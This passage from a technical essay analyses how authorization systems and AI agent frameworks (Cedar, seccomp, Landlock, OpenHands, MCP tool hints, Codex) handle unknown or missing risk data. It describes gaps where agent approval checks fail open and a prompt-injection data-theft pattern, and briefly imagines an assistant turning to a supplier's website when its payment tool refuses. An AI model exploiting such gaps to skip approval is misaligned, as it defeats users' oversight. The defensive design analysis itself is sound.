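A program that reads only the verdict cannot distinguish this Allow from one in which the engine checked every prohibition. Each developer has to remember to write the extra test, and defaults are supposed to protect against that kind of forgetting.

This matters more for AI agents, because their policies often depend on details that the agent itself supplies. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that conditions in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, can refer to a tool call's parameters. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, the documentation for an agent framework, describes a design that denies all tool calls if it cannot establish the user's identity. That handles a missing identity safely, but a rule that forbids calls based on an optional parameter can still fail to evaluate if the agent omits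 that parameter. Whether the call is allowed then depends on how the framework handles Cedar's errors.

### What schema validation catches

Before a policy is used, Cedar can check it against a schema, which lists the application's types of users, resources and actions, along with their attributes. Cedar's documentation gives the example of a policy that refers to "Uzer" instead of "User". Without a schema, Cedar cannot detect the mistake, because both are valid names, and the policy never matches anything. A misspelt prohibition is as easy to miss as a mistyped exclusion in Multics, and it doesn't appear in the diagnostics, because a scope that fails to match is not an error.

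Validation also catches conditions that read undefined attributes or compare text with numbers. If the schema says that a supplier's status is optional, the validator rejects the company's prohibition because it reads the status without checking that there is one. This is a real improvement, since the company learns of the problem before any payment depends on it. But the obvious repair doesn't solve it:

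```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { resource has status &&
       resource.status == "blocked" };
```

This version passes validation and never produces an error. When the status is missing, "resource has status" is false, so the whole condition is false and the prohibition doesn't apply. The payment still goes through, and the diagnostics no longer show anything wrong. Validation ensures that the policy handles a missing status explicitly, but the company has to decide whether a missing status should count as "blocked".

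The schema could instead declare that every supplier has a status. The original prohibition then passes validation, but the error returns if the application sends a supplier record without a status and doesn't first check the record against the schema.

A prohibition can also be absent because the application never gave it to the engine. To save time, an application with thousands of policies can send only the ones relevant to each request. AWS notes that the prohibition on private photos has to accompany every request, because its scope has no limits. If the application omits it, Alice can open the receipt, and the diagnostics again show no error.

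### Writing exceptions that survive missing data

The company's rules are fragile because the permission covers all suppliers and relies on a separate prohibition to remove some of them. It could put the condition in the permission instead:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"assistant",
        action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { resource.status == "approved" };
```

Now a missing status produces an error in the permission. The engine skips that permission, finds no other and refuses the payment. In XACML, the equivalent rule returns NotApplicable or Indeterminate, depending on MustBePresent. Deny-unless-permit turns either result into Deny. Under deny-overrides and permit-overrides, a deny-biased enforcement point also blocks the payment. Of these four combining algorithms, only permit-unless-deny still returns Permit.

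The rewritten permission also requires a positive fact, "approved", whereas the old prohibition checked for a negative one, "blocked". In XACML this matters as much as where the condition appears. OASIS warns about a policy that permits access unless the person is a credit risk. If the engine has no information about this risk, it may grant access, even though the exception is part of the permission. Cedar is safer because a permission that applies "unless" the status is "blocked" produces an error when the status is missing, so the engine skips it and refuses access.

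In another OASIS example, all vice presidents may see unpublished financial data except Joe, whose title is ceremonial and who can be indiscreet. OASIS prefers to define "Vice President" and "Ceremonial Vice President" as separate groups and give access only to the first. Joe then gets no access if his group is missing from a request. OASIS recommends avoiding negative rules where possible, but keeps them in XACML because they can be very efficient and because an organisation may not control how others define its groups.

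There is a further reason to keep prohibitions. Jane wrote the permission that exposed her receipt, and the application's owners could not rely on her, or on every other user, to add the right condition. A central prohibition protects against permissions that other people write badly. Such a prohibition can still handle missing data safely if it applies by default and makes an exception only for a known good status:

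```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
unless { resource has status &&
         resource.status == "approved" };
```

If the status is missing, the "unless" condition is false, so the prohibition applies and the engine refuses the payment. The same happens if the company later introduces a status such as "under review". The drawback is that the assistant cannot pay any supplier until someone has approved it, even a harmless one whose record is incomplete.

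### What the proofs establish

AWS has proved that Cedar denies by default, that prohibitions override permissions, and that the order of evaluation doesn't matter. According to a talk description from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the developers run the working engine and the formal specification on the same random inputs and look for differences, a method called differential random testing.

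Allowing the payment to a supplier without a status is consistent with all of these strong guarantees. Under the theorem about prohibitions, a prohibition that returns true overrides every permission, but the company's original prohibition returned an error. Differential testing would not flag the payment either, because the specification and the engine both skip the failed policy. The proofs show that the engine always follows its rules, but not that skipping a failed prohibition is a good rule.

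The talk description also covers analysis of customers' policies. Cedar's developers kept the language simple enough to translate into logic in a way that is sound, complete and decidable, so an automated tool can check all possible requests without missing cases or raising false alarms, and can always finish. One use is to check whether rewriting a set of policies preserves existing permissions. A company that moved its supplier check from the prohibition into the permission should find that the two versions differ, because the new one refuses payments to suppliers without a status. But if both versions allowed such payments, the tool would correctly report that nothing had changed.

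No analysis of this kind can verify the facts in a request. If a clerk marks a fraudulent supplier as "approved", the permission still applies as written, as it would if a classifier gave an action the wrong risk label. One Cloud Please, a personal blog, describes a similar problem with names. A policy gives the user "John" access to a corporate account. John leaves, another John joins and receives the same identifier, and the old permission now covers the new John. The blog recommends unique identifiers that are never reused. This depends on how the company manages its accounts, which the engine cannot check.

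## What happens to old grants when new categories appear?

A grant can stay in force for years while the software around it changes. Suppose the company gives its assistant a signed token, a short electronic document that a payment service can verify. One line lets the assistant pay suppliers, and another limits each payment to €100. An older payment service may recognise only one of these lines and ignore the other. The assistant can't pay anyone if the service ignores the permission, but it can pay any amount if the service ignores the limit.

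Most cases follow this pattern: ignoring an unrecognised permission fails closed, while ignoring an unrecognised restriction fails open. If each P is the set of actions that one permission allows, and each C is the set that one restriction leaves available, the token allows

A = (P₁ ∪ … ∪ Pₘ) ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Removing a permission can only shrink the set of allowed actions, and removing a restriction can only enlarge it. The same happens when Cedar skips a policy that fails to evaluate: the set can only shrink if the policy was a permission, and can only grow if it was a restriction. An exception to a restriction works like a permission, so ignoring the exception also fails closed.

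Old software can't determine whether a line it doesn't recognise is a permission or a restriction, so the token's format has to indicate which it is.

### How standards mark what the reader must understand

X.509 certificates, which browsers use to check the identity of websites, use a flag to control how software treats fields it doesn't recognise. Under RFC 5280, the internet standard for these certificates, the issuer marks each extra field, or extension, as critical or noncritical (Cooper, 2008, *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile*). Software must reject a certificate with a critical extension it doesn't recognise, but it can ignore an unrecognised noncritical one (Red Hat, *Standard X.509 v3 certificate extensions*). The flag is off by default, so if an issuer adds a restriction and forgets to set the flag, older software that doesn't recognise the restriction can ignore it.

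The same distinction applies inside some extensions. One lists the purposes a certificate may serve, such as identifying a website, and a browser needs to recognise only the purpose it is checking for. Another limits the names a certificate authority may issue certificates for. If a browser can't process a limit that applies to the name it is checking, it must reject the certificate. A reply on a FreeLists mailing list about X.509 notes that the general rule seems to require rejection in both cases, but argues for accepting unfamiliar purposes and enforcing every name limit.

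Rejecting what software doesn't recognise can harm users until developers add the missing support. A developer wrote in Mozilla's bug tracker that Mozilla's certificate library was rejecting Korean users' certificates because they contained critical policy extensions, and that full support in the browser was about a year away. The developer proposed a three-line change that would declare the extensions supported and then ignore them, but admitted that this followed neither the letter nor the spirit of the standard. The change would have worked because the critical flag only makes software check its own list of supported extensions.

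Signed web tokens use a list instead of a flag. *JSON Web Signature (JWS)* (RFC 7515; Jones, 2015) defines a "crit" header that names the extensions a recipient must understand and process. If the recipient doesn't support one of them, the token is invalid. Recipients ignore unfamiliar headers that aren't on the list.

Some libraries skip this check. Mondoo's *GHSA-hm7r-c7qw-ghp6*, a vulnerability record, gives the example of a token that claims the administrator role and lists a critical extension requiring a second proof of identity. The JavaScript library fast-jwt doesn't support the extension but accepts the token. Miggo's *CVE-2025-59420* describes the same fault in a Python library and warns that a company's gateway may reject a token that a server behind it accepts. Tests that use only ordinary tokens would miss the fault, because a library that ignores "crit" handles those correctly.

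Macaroons, a token design that Birgisson and colleagues published in 2014, remove the need for a flag. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a condition, called a caveat, and every caveat is a restriction. The service that issues the token computes its first signature from a secret key k and an identifier. Each new caveat c then goes through a keyed hash function, with the previous signature as the key:

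s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)
sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

The holder passes on only the latest signature. The next holder can add another caveat but can't remove one, because that would require recovering an earlier signature. The company could take a token that allows payments, add the caveat "at most €100" and give it to the assistant. The service recomputes the signatures and checks that every caveat holds. It refuses the request if it doesn't recognise a caveat, because it can't establish that the caveat holds. Caveats therefore don't need to be marked as critical, but a new type of caveat is useless until the service supports it.

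OAuth, a standard that lets one application act for a user in another, contains both approaches. In its original form, RFC 6749, an application requests scopes, which are short labels such as "read calendar". The server may ignore some of them, but it must tell the application what it granted if that differs from the request. Dropping an unknown scope is safe because it leaves the application with less access.

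*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) lets an application send a more detailed request, such as one to pay a certain amount to a certain supplier. The server must refuse a request if its type is unknown or if it contains an unknown field. Refusing unknown fields is essential, because the unknown field might be the limit on the amount. Refusing unknown types is stricter than safety requires, because dropping the whole item would only grant less, but it makes it clear immediately that the application won't get what it asked for.

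### Seccomp refuses what Landlock leaves alone

Linux has two mechanisms that treat new actions in opposite ways. The first, seccomp, filters system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system's kernel. The Linux manual page *seccomp(2)* strongly recommends an allowlist, because a denylist has to be updated whenever the kernel gains a dangerous call. A denylist can also miss a call it names. On common 64-bit processors, a malicious program can sometimes set an extra bit in the call's number and reach the same function under a number that isn't on the list. An allowlist refuses both the altered number and any call added to the kernel after the list was written.

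The second mechanism, Landlock, lets a program give up access it doesn't need, which limits what an attacker who takes control of the program can reach. The program first declares which types of access it wants to restrict. The kernel then refuses those types except where the program has added a rule that allows them, but it does not restrict types the program hasn't declared. In *Landlock*, its designer Salaün (2024) calls this denial by default with a fixed set of access rights.

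The first version of Landlock had no category for truncation, which means shortening or emptying a file, so a program that had given up the right to write to files could still empty one. The third version added a truncation right. A program that declares only the original rights can still truncate files on the newest kernel, because its declaration doesn't include truncation.

Landlock's designers accepted this gap for compatibility. Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock*, the kernel's documentation, that programs must declare what they restrict so that sandboxing "will not get stricter with a system update" and break them. Linux distributions often offer several kernels with the same programs, so developers can't know which kernel their program will run on. If an update could break a working program, many developers would probably leave the sandbox out.

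The open default is also less risky here than it would be for the assistant's grant. Landlock can only take away access that a program already has, so an undeclared action is still subject to all of Linux's other checks. A grant to the assistant gives it access, and there may be no other check on a payment.

Landlock itself treats unknown restrictions differently from unknown permissions. If a program tries to restrict a type of access that an older kernel doesn't recognise, the kernel returns an error. Otherwise the program would run as if the restriction were in force. Salaün recommends that programs check the kernel's version first and drop any restrictions it can't enforce, since partial protection is better than none. Some access then stays unrestricted, but by the developer's choice. Unknown permissions don't require this check. If a rule allows a capability (one of the separate powers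 of a Linux administrator) that doesn't exist on the running kernel, the kernel accepts the rule, and it has no effect.

New types of access remain open under an old Landlock declaration, but Landlock's twelfth version added rules for capabilities that keep new ones closed. A program declares that it restricts capabilities as a whole and then lists the ones it needs. If a later kernel adds a new capability, Landlock denies it until a rule allows it.

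An older exception is moving files between directories. The first version blocked restricted programs from doing this, whether or not they had declared it, because a file could gain looser permissions in its new location. The second version added a right that allows such moves under certain conditions. This order causes fewer problems than the one for truncation, because programs that ignored the new right were no worse off than before and no old declaration became looser.

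### The clone3 failure

In 2021, seccomp's strict treatment of new calls broke a large number of programs, many of them in containers. A container packages a program with its own system libraries but shares the host machine's kernel. Docker, a widely used container system, applies a seccomp allowlist by default, and the list didn't include clone3, a newer system call for starting processes and threads.

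This did no harm as long as programs used the older call, clone. Then glibc, the library through which most Linux programs reach the kernel, began trying clone3 first. Florian Weimer warned in his notice of the change that container tools might need updates (quoted in markus, 2021, *glibc with clone3 in the CentOS 9 buildroot*). The kernel didn't have to support clone3, but the call now had to either work or fail with the proper error.

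Docker's filter refused clone3 with the Linux error code EPERM, which means that the operation is not permitted, and glibc treated that as final. Programs that needed threads failed as a result. If the filter had returned ENOSYS, which means that the kernel doesn't have the requested function, glibc would have tried clone, which the filter allowed for creating threads. Pagure's *[azure] clone3 and glibc 2.34 in container* records one case, in which a program that keeps a computer's clock accurate couldn't create a thread because the filter had refused clone3 (system call 435).

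The developers of runc, the program that starts Docker's containers, had tried to prevent this kind of failure. Linux numbers its system calls roughly in the order it adds them. If a call's number was higher than every number in the filter, runc returned ENOSYS, because the developers assumed that the filter's author hadn't known about the call. If a call left out of the filter had a lower number, runc treated the omission as deliberate and returned EPERM, which Sarai, a runc maintainer, says they wanted to preserve for such cases.

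The guess failed for clone3. According to a comment on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, Docker's list included a call with a higher number than clone3, which made the omission of clone3 look deliberate. The commenter also noticed that the library that translates call names into numbers ignores names it doesn't recognise. When an update adds a newer name from the list to the library, the highest recognised number rises, and some of the calls below it may switch from ENOSYS to EPERM. The update can therefore change how the system refuses calls that nobody has made a decision about.

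Docker's developers couldn't simply allow clone3, because its options are inside a data structure that a seccomp filter can't read. The older call, clone, passes its options directly, so the filter can inspect them and block the dangerous ones. GitHub's *[20.10 backport] seccomp* describes the fix: Docker kept refusing clone3 but returned ENOSYS, so programs fall back to clone and the filter checks their options as before. Berrangé, in *seccomp*, made the same change for QEMU, a program that emulates whole computers, and neither fix relaxed the restriction on creating processes.

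Until the fix reached them, some projects ran their containers without the seccomp filter or gave them full privileges, which also removed the protection against every other dangerous call. Vorel (2021) reports that ALT Linux developers changed glibc to fall back to clone after EPERM too. That worked for clone3, but it isn't a general solution, because a call that checks access to a file can correctly return EPERM, and the program can't tell whether the code came from the file's permissions or the filter.

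In the runc GitHub discussion *seccomp filter should return ENOSYS for unknown syscalls*, developers debated how filters should handle new system calls. One suggested listing the calls to block, even though such a list would fail open for new ones. Others replied that failing closed was right and only the error code was wrong. A filter that returns ENOSYS for new calls behaves like an old kernel, which programs can already handle. One participant said that Docker was using the same error code for calls the filter's author had decided to block and calls that didn't exist when the author wrote the list. The proposed fix was to record in each filter the highest call number its author knew, so that runc could reliably identify newer calls.

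Landlock's designers also chose its error codes carefully. When a program isn't allowed to move a file to another directory, Landlock often returns EXDEV, the error code for moving a file between file systems. Many programs respond to this code by copying the file and deleting the original, and Landlock checks both steps. If the program lacks permission to create the copy, Landlock returns an ordinary permission error instead, so the program doesn't attempt a copy that would fail.

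These fallbacks are safe because the system checks the second route as strictly as the first. The assistant's payment is riskier. If its payment tool reports "not available", the assistant may try the supplier's website, and a poor classifier could label that attempt "opens web pages". It would be better for the tool to report that the existing grant doesn't cover payments and to include instructions for requesting approval. IETF's *draft-zehavi-oauth-rar-metadata-04* proposes something similar for OAuth, with a standard error for insufficient authorisation and structured instructions for fixing the problem.

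### Versions, renewed consent and wildcards

The runc proposal amounts to storing a vocabulary version with the grant. A system can apply the idea to any kind of grant by recording when each category first appeared:

```
function covers_at_version(G, R):
    for each risk in R:
        if risk is not in vocabulary(G.version): return false
    return covers(G, R)
```

The extra check changes nothing for a plain list of categories, but it stops risk ceilings and grants stored as "everything except" from expanding to include new categories. It doesn't help if a category keeps its name while its meaning broadens. If the vendor decides that "edits files" now includes changing the computer's settings, the check still passes because the category is in the old vocabulary, and the user's grant covers something she never approved. To prevent this, the system has to version the definitions as well as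 the names, or the designers have to introduce a new name whenever a category becomes broader.

Chrome extensions are an example of renewed consent. If an update needs a permission that triggers a new warning, the user's old approval doesn't carry over, and Chrome disables the extension until she accepts. But if she refuses, she loses the whole extension, including the features she approved earlier. Developers can avoid this by making the permission optional and requesting it when the user first needs the feature.

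When an extension requests a new permission, Chrome asks the user for consent again only if the permission adds a warning. An extension that can already read and change data on every website can gain access to the list of open tabs without new consent, because the existing warning is broader. This is reasonable as long as the first warning includes the second. Chrome also doesn't ask again if an existing permission becomes more powerful while the extension stays the same, for example because people now do their banking in the browser.

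In AWS's access policies, the wildcard pattern "s3:\*" covers every action in the S3 storage service, including those AWS adds later. A narrower pattern such as "s3:Get\*" also covers any future action whose name starts with "Get", so what it covers depends on how AWS's engineers name new actions. An administrator who writes either pattern in a permission has approved actions that nobody has described yet. This saves work and may be what the administrator wants for a team that owns the whole service.

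The same wildcard fails closed in a prohibition. A rule that denies "s3:\*" also blocks S3 actions added later, whereas a prohibition that lists actions by name falls out of date like any other denylist. AWS also lets administrators write "everything except these actions", which admits new actions in a permission and blocks them in a prohibition.

Salaün warns against using blanket sets to choose which refusals Landlock leaves out of the log. A program can turn off logging for certain refusals, for instance because an old component keeps requesting a capability it doesn't need. If the program does this for every capability the running kernel knows, the set expands whenever a newer kernel adds capabilities. The kernel still refuses the new capabilities, but it doesn't log those refusals.

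### Splitting one category into two

A vocabulary can also grow because designers divide an existing category. Suppose the assistant's user has approved "reads files" and "edits files". The vendor later realises that some files in a project are scripts that the computer runs automatically, so an assistant that edits them can make the computer do almost anything. It replaces "edits files" with "edits documents" and "edits scripts". The old grant still contains the label "edits files", which the classifier no longer returns, and the vendor can convert it in several ways:

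| Request | Before the split | Leave the old label | Replace it with both new labels | Replace it with "edits documents" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a report | Allow | Ask | Allow | Allow |
| Edit an automatic script | Allow | Ask | Allow | Ask |

None of these choices enlarges the grant. Leaving the old label in place fails closed, but the assistant then asks about every edit, including the ones the user clearly approved. Replacing it with both new labels preserves exactly what the old grant allowed, which suits a split made only to offer finer control. Here the vendor split the category because it had found a danger the user probably hadn't considered, so the last option is better. She has to answer one question, and only if the assistant needs to edit a script.

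In 2020, Linux developers created narrower capabilities for some tasks covered by CAP_SYS_ADMIN, the system's broadest capability, such as performance monitoring. They let programs with CAP_SYS_ADMIN continue doing those tasks so that existing software would keep working. Administrators could give new programs only the narrower capabilities they needed. However, a program with the old grant keeps its excess power until someone replaces that grant.

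Replacing an old label with both new ones is safe only if the new categories include nothing that was outside the old one. For example, if the vendor also moves changes to system settings from "unknown" to "edits scripts", a user given both labels gains permission to change settings. Before converting any grants, the vendor should compare the actions in the old and new categories and treat any additions as unapproved.

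Leaving the old label unchanged was the most cautious choice in the first example, but it is dangerous when the category being split is a restriction. Suppose a user's grant says "everything except deleting files", and the vendor moves emptying a file from "deletes files" into a new category, "empties files". Unless the conversion adds the new category to the exception, the assistant can now empty files, which the grant previously forbade.

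Splitting a right in two can also create a distinction that the system can't fully enforce. Landlock treats writing to a file and truncating it as separate rights, but Salaün strongly recommends that developers grant both or neither. Programs often truncate an existing file when they overwrite it, so a program allowed to write but not truncate can fail during an ordinary save. On some file systems, the same program can still shorten the file through a different system call that needs only the right to write.

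## How do AI agent frameworks treat actions of unknown risk?

An AI agent can write a command that nobody has run before, so the software around the model often has to assess actions that are not on any list. This software, called an agent framework, passes the model's requests to tools and decides which need the user's approval. OpenHands, the toolkit for coding agents that does not rank "unknown" against other risk levels, splits this decision between two components. A security analyser rates the risk of each action, and a confirmation policy uses the rating to decide whether to ask the user.

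### How OpenHands decides whether to ask

The analyser rates each action LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or UNKNOWN. According to OpenHands' *Security*, an overview of the design, LOW is for read-only actions, MEDIUM for changes to the user's data, such as editing a file, and HIGH for dangerous operations, such as deleting files or running system commands. UNKNOWN means that the analyser did not examine the action or could not determine its risk.

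By default, the agent's own model rates the risk of its actions. OpenHands adds a required risk field to every tool that can change something, and the model fills it in as it writes the command. This avoids an extra model call, but it means the model rates actions it proposed itself. If the model gives no rating, OpenHands uses UNKNOWN. *Security & Action Confirmation*, OpenHands' developers' guide, describes a separate model doing the rating, which doesn't match the other two documents. It also states that the model can be manipulated.

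The default policy, ConfirmRisky, works roughly like this:

```
function should_ask(risk = UNKNOWN):
    if risk is UNKNOWN: return confirm_unknown
    return risk is at or above threshold
```

A missing rating counts as UNKNOWN. The policy deals with UNKNOWN before it applies the threshold, because comparing UNKNOWN with another level raises an error. If a developer wrote a new policy and forgot this step, the program would fail at the first UNKNOWN instead of quietly running the action. Unless someone changes the settings, confirm_unknown is on and the threshold is HIGH. The full set of outcomes is:

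| Rating | Threshold HIGH | Threshold MEDIUM | Threshold LOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | Run | Run | Ask |
| MEDIUM | Run | Ask | Ask |
| HIGH | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| UNKNOWN, confirm_unknown on | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| UNKNOWN, confirm_unknown off | Run | Run | Run |

By default, the policy lets the agent take actions rated up to MEDIUM without asking, but not actions of unrecognised risk, as the fail-closed principle requires. The settings in the last row break this principle. With the threshold at LOW and confirm_unknown off, the agent asks before listing the files in a folder but runs an action that the analyser couldn't classify without asking. A developer could create this combination unintentionally by tightening the threshold after someone else had switched off confirm_unknown to reduce the number of prompts.

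OpenHands also has an analyser, intended for development and trusted environments, that always returns UNKNOWN without doing any analysis. Under the default policy, an agent with this analyser asks for confirmation before every action, but if confirm_unknown is off, the agent never asks, whatever the threshold.

The approval prompt can also fail. The guide's example program asks the user to type "yes" or "no", and it rejects the action if the input ends before the user answers.

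### How an UNKNOWN can get lost

An UNKNOWN rating may be discarded before it reaches the policy. OpenHands lets developers combine several analysers in an ensemble, which takes the highest risk that any of them reports. If at least one returns LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH, the ensemble discards every UNKNOWN. For example, if one analyser rates the assistant's payment LOW because it found nothing suspicious, and another returns UNKNOWN because it has no information about payments, the ensemble returns LOW and the payment goes through without a prompt.

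OpenHands says in the same guide that UNKNOWN means "I don't know", not "safe". But when another analyser has returned a level, discarding UNKNOWN has the same effect as ranking it below LOW. It also violates the rule that removing information must never widen access. For example, the agent asks for approval if one analyser returns HIGH and the other LOW, but it runs the action if the first analyser loses the information behind its rating and returns UNKNOWN instead.

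A setting called propagate_unknown fixes this by preserving even a single UNKNOWN, which then requires confirmation if the policy has confirm_unknown on. By default, propagate_unknown is off, presumably because an analyser that specialises in one kind of threat would return UNKNOWN for much of what an agent does.

An analyser can also fail to return UNKNOWN in the first place. The guide's sample of a custom analyser does roughly this:

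```
if the action contains "rm -rf", "sudo" or "chmod 777": return HIGH
if it contains "curl", "wget" or "git clone": return MEDIUM
return LOW
```

The HIGH patterns cover forced deletion, administrator powers and files opened to everyone, while the MEDIUM ones cover downloads. Everything else is LOW, including a call to a payment tool and an action with no content, which the sample analyser converts to empty text that matches no pattern. The sample is therefore a denylist, even though the framework has a category, UNKNOWN, for unrecognised risks. Adding this analyser to an ensemble would remove every UNKNOWN returned by the others, because it always returns a definite level.

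Changing the last line to return UNKNOWN would make the agent ask about nearly everything, including listing a folder. The analyser needs a list of safe actions as well:

```
if the action matches a dangerous pattern: return HIGH or MEDIUM
if the action is on the list of safe actions: return LOW
return UNKNOWN
```

This is more work, and someone has to maintain the list of safe actions. The sample probably leaves it out because it is meant to show developers how to connect an analyser, but developers copy samples into their own code.

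The same question arises for OpenHands' built-in pattern analyser, which searches commands for signs of known threats. The guide doesn't specify what it returns when it finds none. If it returns LOW, it behaves like the sample and hides the UNKNOWNs of any analyser used with it. If it returns UNKNOWN, an agent that uses it alone must ask about every harmless command. Developers should test it with a harmless command and an unfamiliar tool before they trust the default settings. The guide also lists kinds of content that the built-in analysers miss, and recommends running the agent in an isolated container.

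*AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions against a list of policy rules and 42 patterns, which are grouped under files, shell commands, networks and credentials. When nothing matches, the system's explicit default is to allow the action, although an operator can change this to "review". The payment would probably go through under that default, since it need not look like an attack in any of the four groups.

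### Tool hints in the Model Context Protocol

OpenHands rates individual actions, but agents do much of their work through tools that other people wrote. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to these tools. A program called a server offers the tools, and the agent's application, called the client, lets the model use them. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. An MCP blog post describes these hints as a basic vocabulary of risk.

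| Hint | What it indicates | Value if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | No |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | Yes |
| idempotentHint | The client can safely repeat the same call | No |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems or people | Yes |

The Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotations* reference adds that destructiveHint has meaning only when readOnlyHint is false. A tool with no hints is therefore treated as one that changes things, may destroy them, can't safely run twice and reaches the outside world. This default is cautious, but it treats unknown risk as equal to the worst known category rather than worse, so a user who has approved destructive tools that reach the outside world has also approved every unlabelled tool.

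The vocabulary is also too small to describe the risk of the assistant's payment. A payment tool changes something, so it isn't read-only. Its author could reasonably mark it as non-destructive, because it only adds a transaction. A client that asks for approval only for destructive tools would then make the payment without a prompt, even though the author labelled the tool honestly.

Hints can also be false. For example, a server can mark a tool as read-only even though it deletes files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore hints from untrusted servers. The resulting specification calls all of these flags hints and instructs clients to distrust them unless they trust the server. The Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, part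 of the protocol's TypeScript toolkit, goes further and instructs clients never to base decisions about using a tool on an untrusted server's hints.

Taken literally, that rule is stricter than it needs to be. A client can safely accept a warning such as "destructive" from any server, because a false one only adds a prompt. But it must not accept a reassurance such as "read-only" from a server it doesn't trust, because a false one can remove a prompt that should have appeared. Similarly, old software can safely ignore a permission it doesn't recognise, but not a restriction.

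In practice, the hints have less effect than intended. The blog post, written about a year after they appeared, reports that many servers ship without them and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. Most clients treat installing a server as a sign that the user trusts it, and none displays the hints in its approval prompts. The post attributes this partly to users wanting different things. Developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and prefer to isolate the agent, while companies want more detailed hints than the protocol offers. The maintainers were giving their impressions, not survey results, but they had little reason to understate adoption.

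The post lists five open proposals for new annotations or related features. One from GitHub and OpenAI, based on gaps they found while running MCP in production, would describe trust and the sensitivity of data. Others would mark secrets or unsafe output. An interest group's charter, published on a Model Context Protocol site, later put the number at six and includes the question of whether hints should be able to change while a tool is in use. Jonathan Hefner, one of the maintainers, couldn't see how some of the proposed annotations would change a client's behaviour, and the post's first question for any new annotation is what a client would do differently because of it.

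New hints would also have the compatibility problem that X.509 solves with its critical flag. The post notes that existing clients won't read keys they don't recognise, so if a future version added a "spends money" hint, they would ignore it. The cautious defaults wouldn't help, because they apply only when a known hint is missing.

### ToolUniverse fills in the blanks

The protocol's cautious default applies only if a hint is still missing when the tool's definition reaches the client. ToolUniverse, a library from a Harvard laboratory, fills in two of the four hints itself. As of May 2026, its source code marks every tool as read-only and non-destructive unless a more specific setting applies. According to a comment in the code, this is because most of the tools are read-only database queries.

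The code starts with these values and then checks for exceptions by type of tool, by category and finally in the tool's own settings. It has exceptions that mark tools that run Python code as destructive and tools that combine other tools as able to make changes. Tools that contain agents are also read-only by default, because the code has no exception for them, although its comments give them as an example of a type that could have one.

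ToolUniverse's default label, "read-only", is correct for a database query and saves developers from labelling each tool by hand. But if someone adds a tool that changes data and forgets to label it, the client also receives "read-only" and can't tell that nobody checked the label. A client that trusts the server may then skip the approval prompt. Without the default, the client would receive no hint and assume the tool could cause harm.

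A careful developer can also mislabel a tool. Suppose she adds a tool that deletes records and sets only destructiveHint to "yes". The code leaves readOnlyHint at its default, so the tool is labelled both destructive and read-only. Under the protocol, destructiveHint has no meaning for a read-only tool, so a client that follows this rule will ignore her warning.

ToolUniverse could fix this problem by marking its database queries as read-only by type, which its code already supports, and leaving the hints for every other tool blank. The protocol's cautious defaults still apply to the two remaining hints, idempotentHint and openWorldHint, because they appear only in a comment about future extensions. The draft values in that comment would make these hints less cautious too.

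### Combinations that no label describes

Even accurate labels describe one tool at a time, so they can miss risks that come from combining tools. The programmer Simon Willison calls three abilities that together make data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Language models follow instructions they find in text and can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's. An attacker's message can therefore lead an agent with all three abilities to fetch private data and send it out. According to the Model Context Protocol post, researchers have demonstrated this with a calendar tool and a tool that runs code.

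Suppose the user has approved the labels "reads files" and "opens web pages". The assistant reads her project files, opens a page that contains hidden instructions and then opens another page whose address includes her data. Every request passes the coverage test because its labels are accurate and she has approved them.

A combined category, which a designer could add for a single request with several effects, doesn't help here because the danger builds up over several requests. The framework has to remember what has already happened in the session. A commenter quoted in the post suggests labelling tools by these three abilities and restricting outside communication once the agent has read untrusted content. A simple version might be:

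```
session = {}
for each request:
    P = properties(request)
    after = session + P
    if P includes outside communication
       and after includes private data and untrusted content:
        ask the user
    otherwise: apply the usual coverage test
    if the request ran: session = after
```

When the assistant reads the files, "private data" enters the session. Opening a page requires outside communication and brings in untrusted content, so the program prompts the user before opening the first page. This is earlier than necessary, because the page's content can't influence the request that fetches it. A more precise program would record the untrusted content only after the request ran, and would prompt the user at the second page.

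For this to fail closed, a tool without labels must be treated as having all three properties. A single unlabelled tool then puts the whole session on alert. Several open MCP proposals would add such labels, since users often combine tools from different servers and no server's author can know which other tools are present. The labels would still be only hints. For anyone who needs a guarantee that data can't leave, the post recommends network controls or isolation.

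### Codex restricts what a command can reach

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies less on labels when it runs commands on the user's computer. A May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers. A sandbox enforced by the operating system determines what a command can do, and an approval policy determines when Codex has to ask the user.

By default, commands run by Codex have no network access and can write only to the current project folder and temporary directories. Codex edits files and runs commands there without asking, but requests approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. If the assistant worked this way, it could run any script in the project folder to try to pay the invoice, but the script couldn't contact the hosting company without the user's permission, even if the system didn't recognise it as a payment.

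This also breaks up the dangerous combination, because a command that reads private files has no direct way to send them out. Web search still works by default, but it returns results from an index OpenAI maintains rather than from live pages. OpenAI warns that users should still treat these results as untrusted.

OpenHands, by contrast, runs the agent without isolation by default. Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* that the earlier version assumed every tool call ran inside a container, which made it awkward to run agents directly on a user's computer. The new version makes isolation optional. Without it, an action that an analyser wrongly rates LOW can reach whatever the agent's process can reach. The same mistake would matter much less under Codex's defaults, because its limits on what an action can reach don't depend on the rating.

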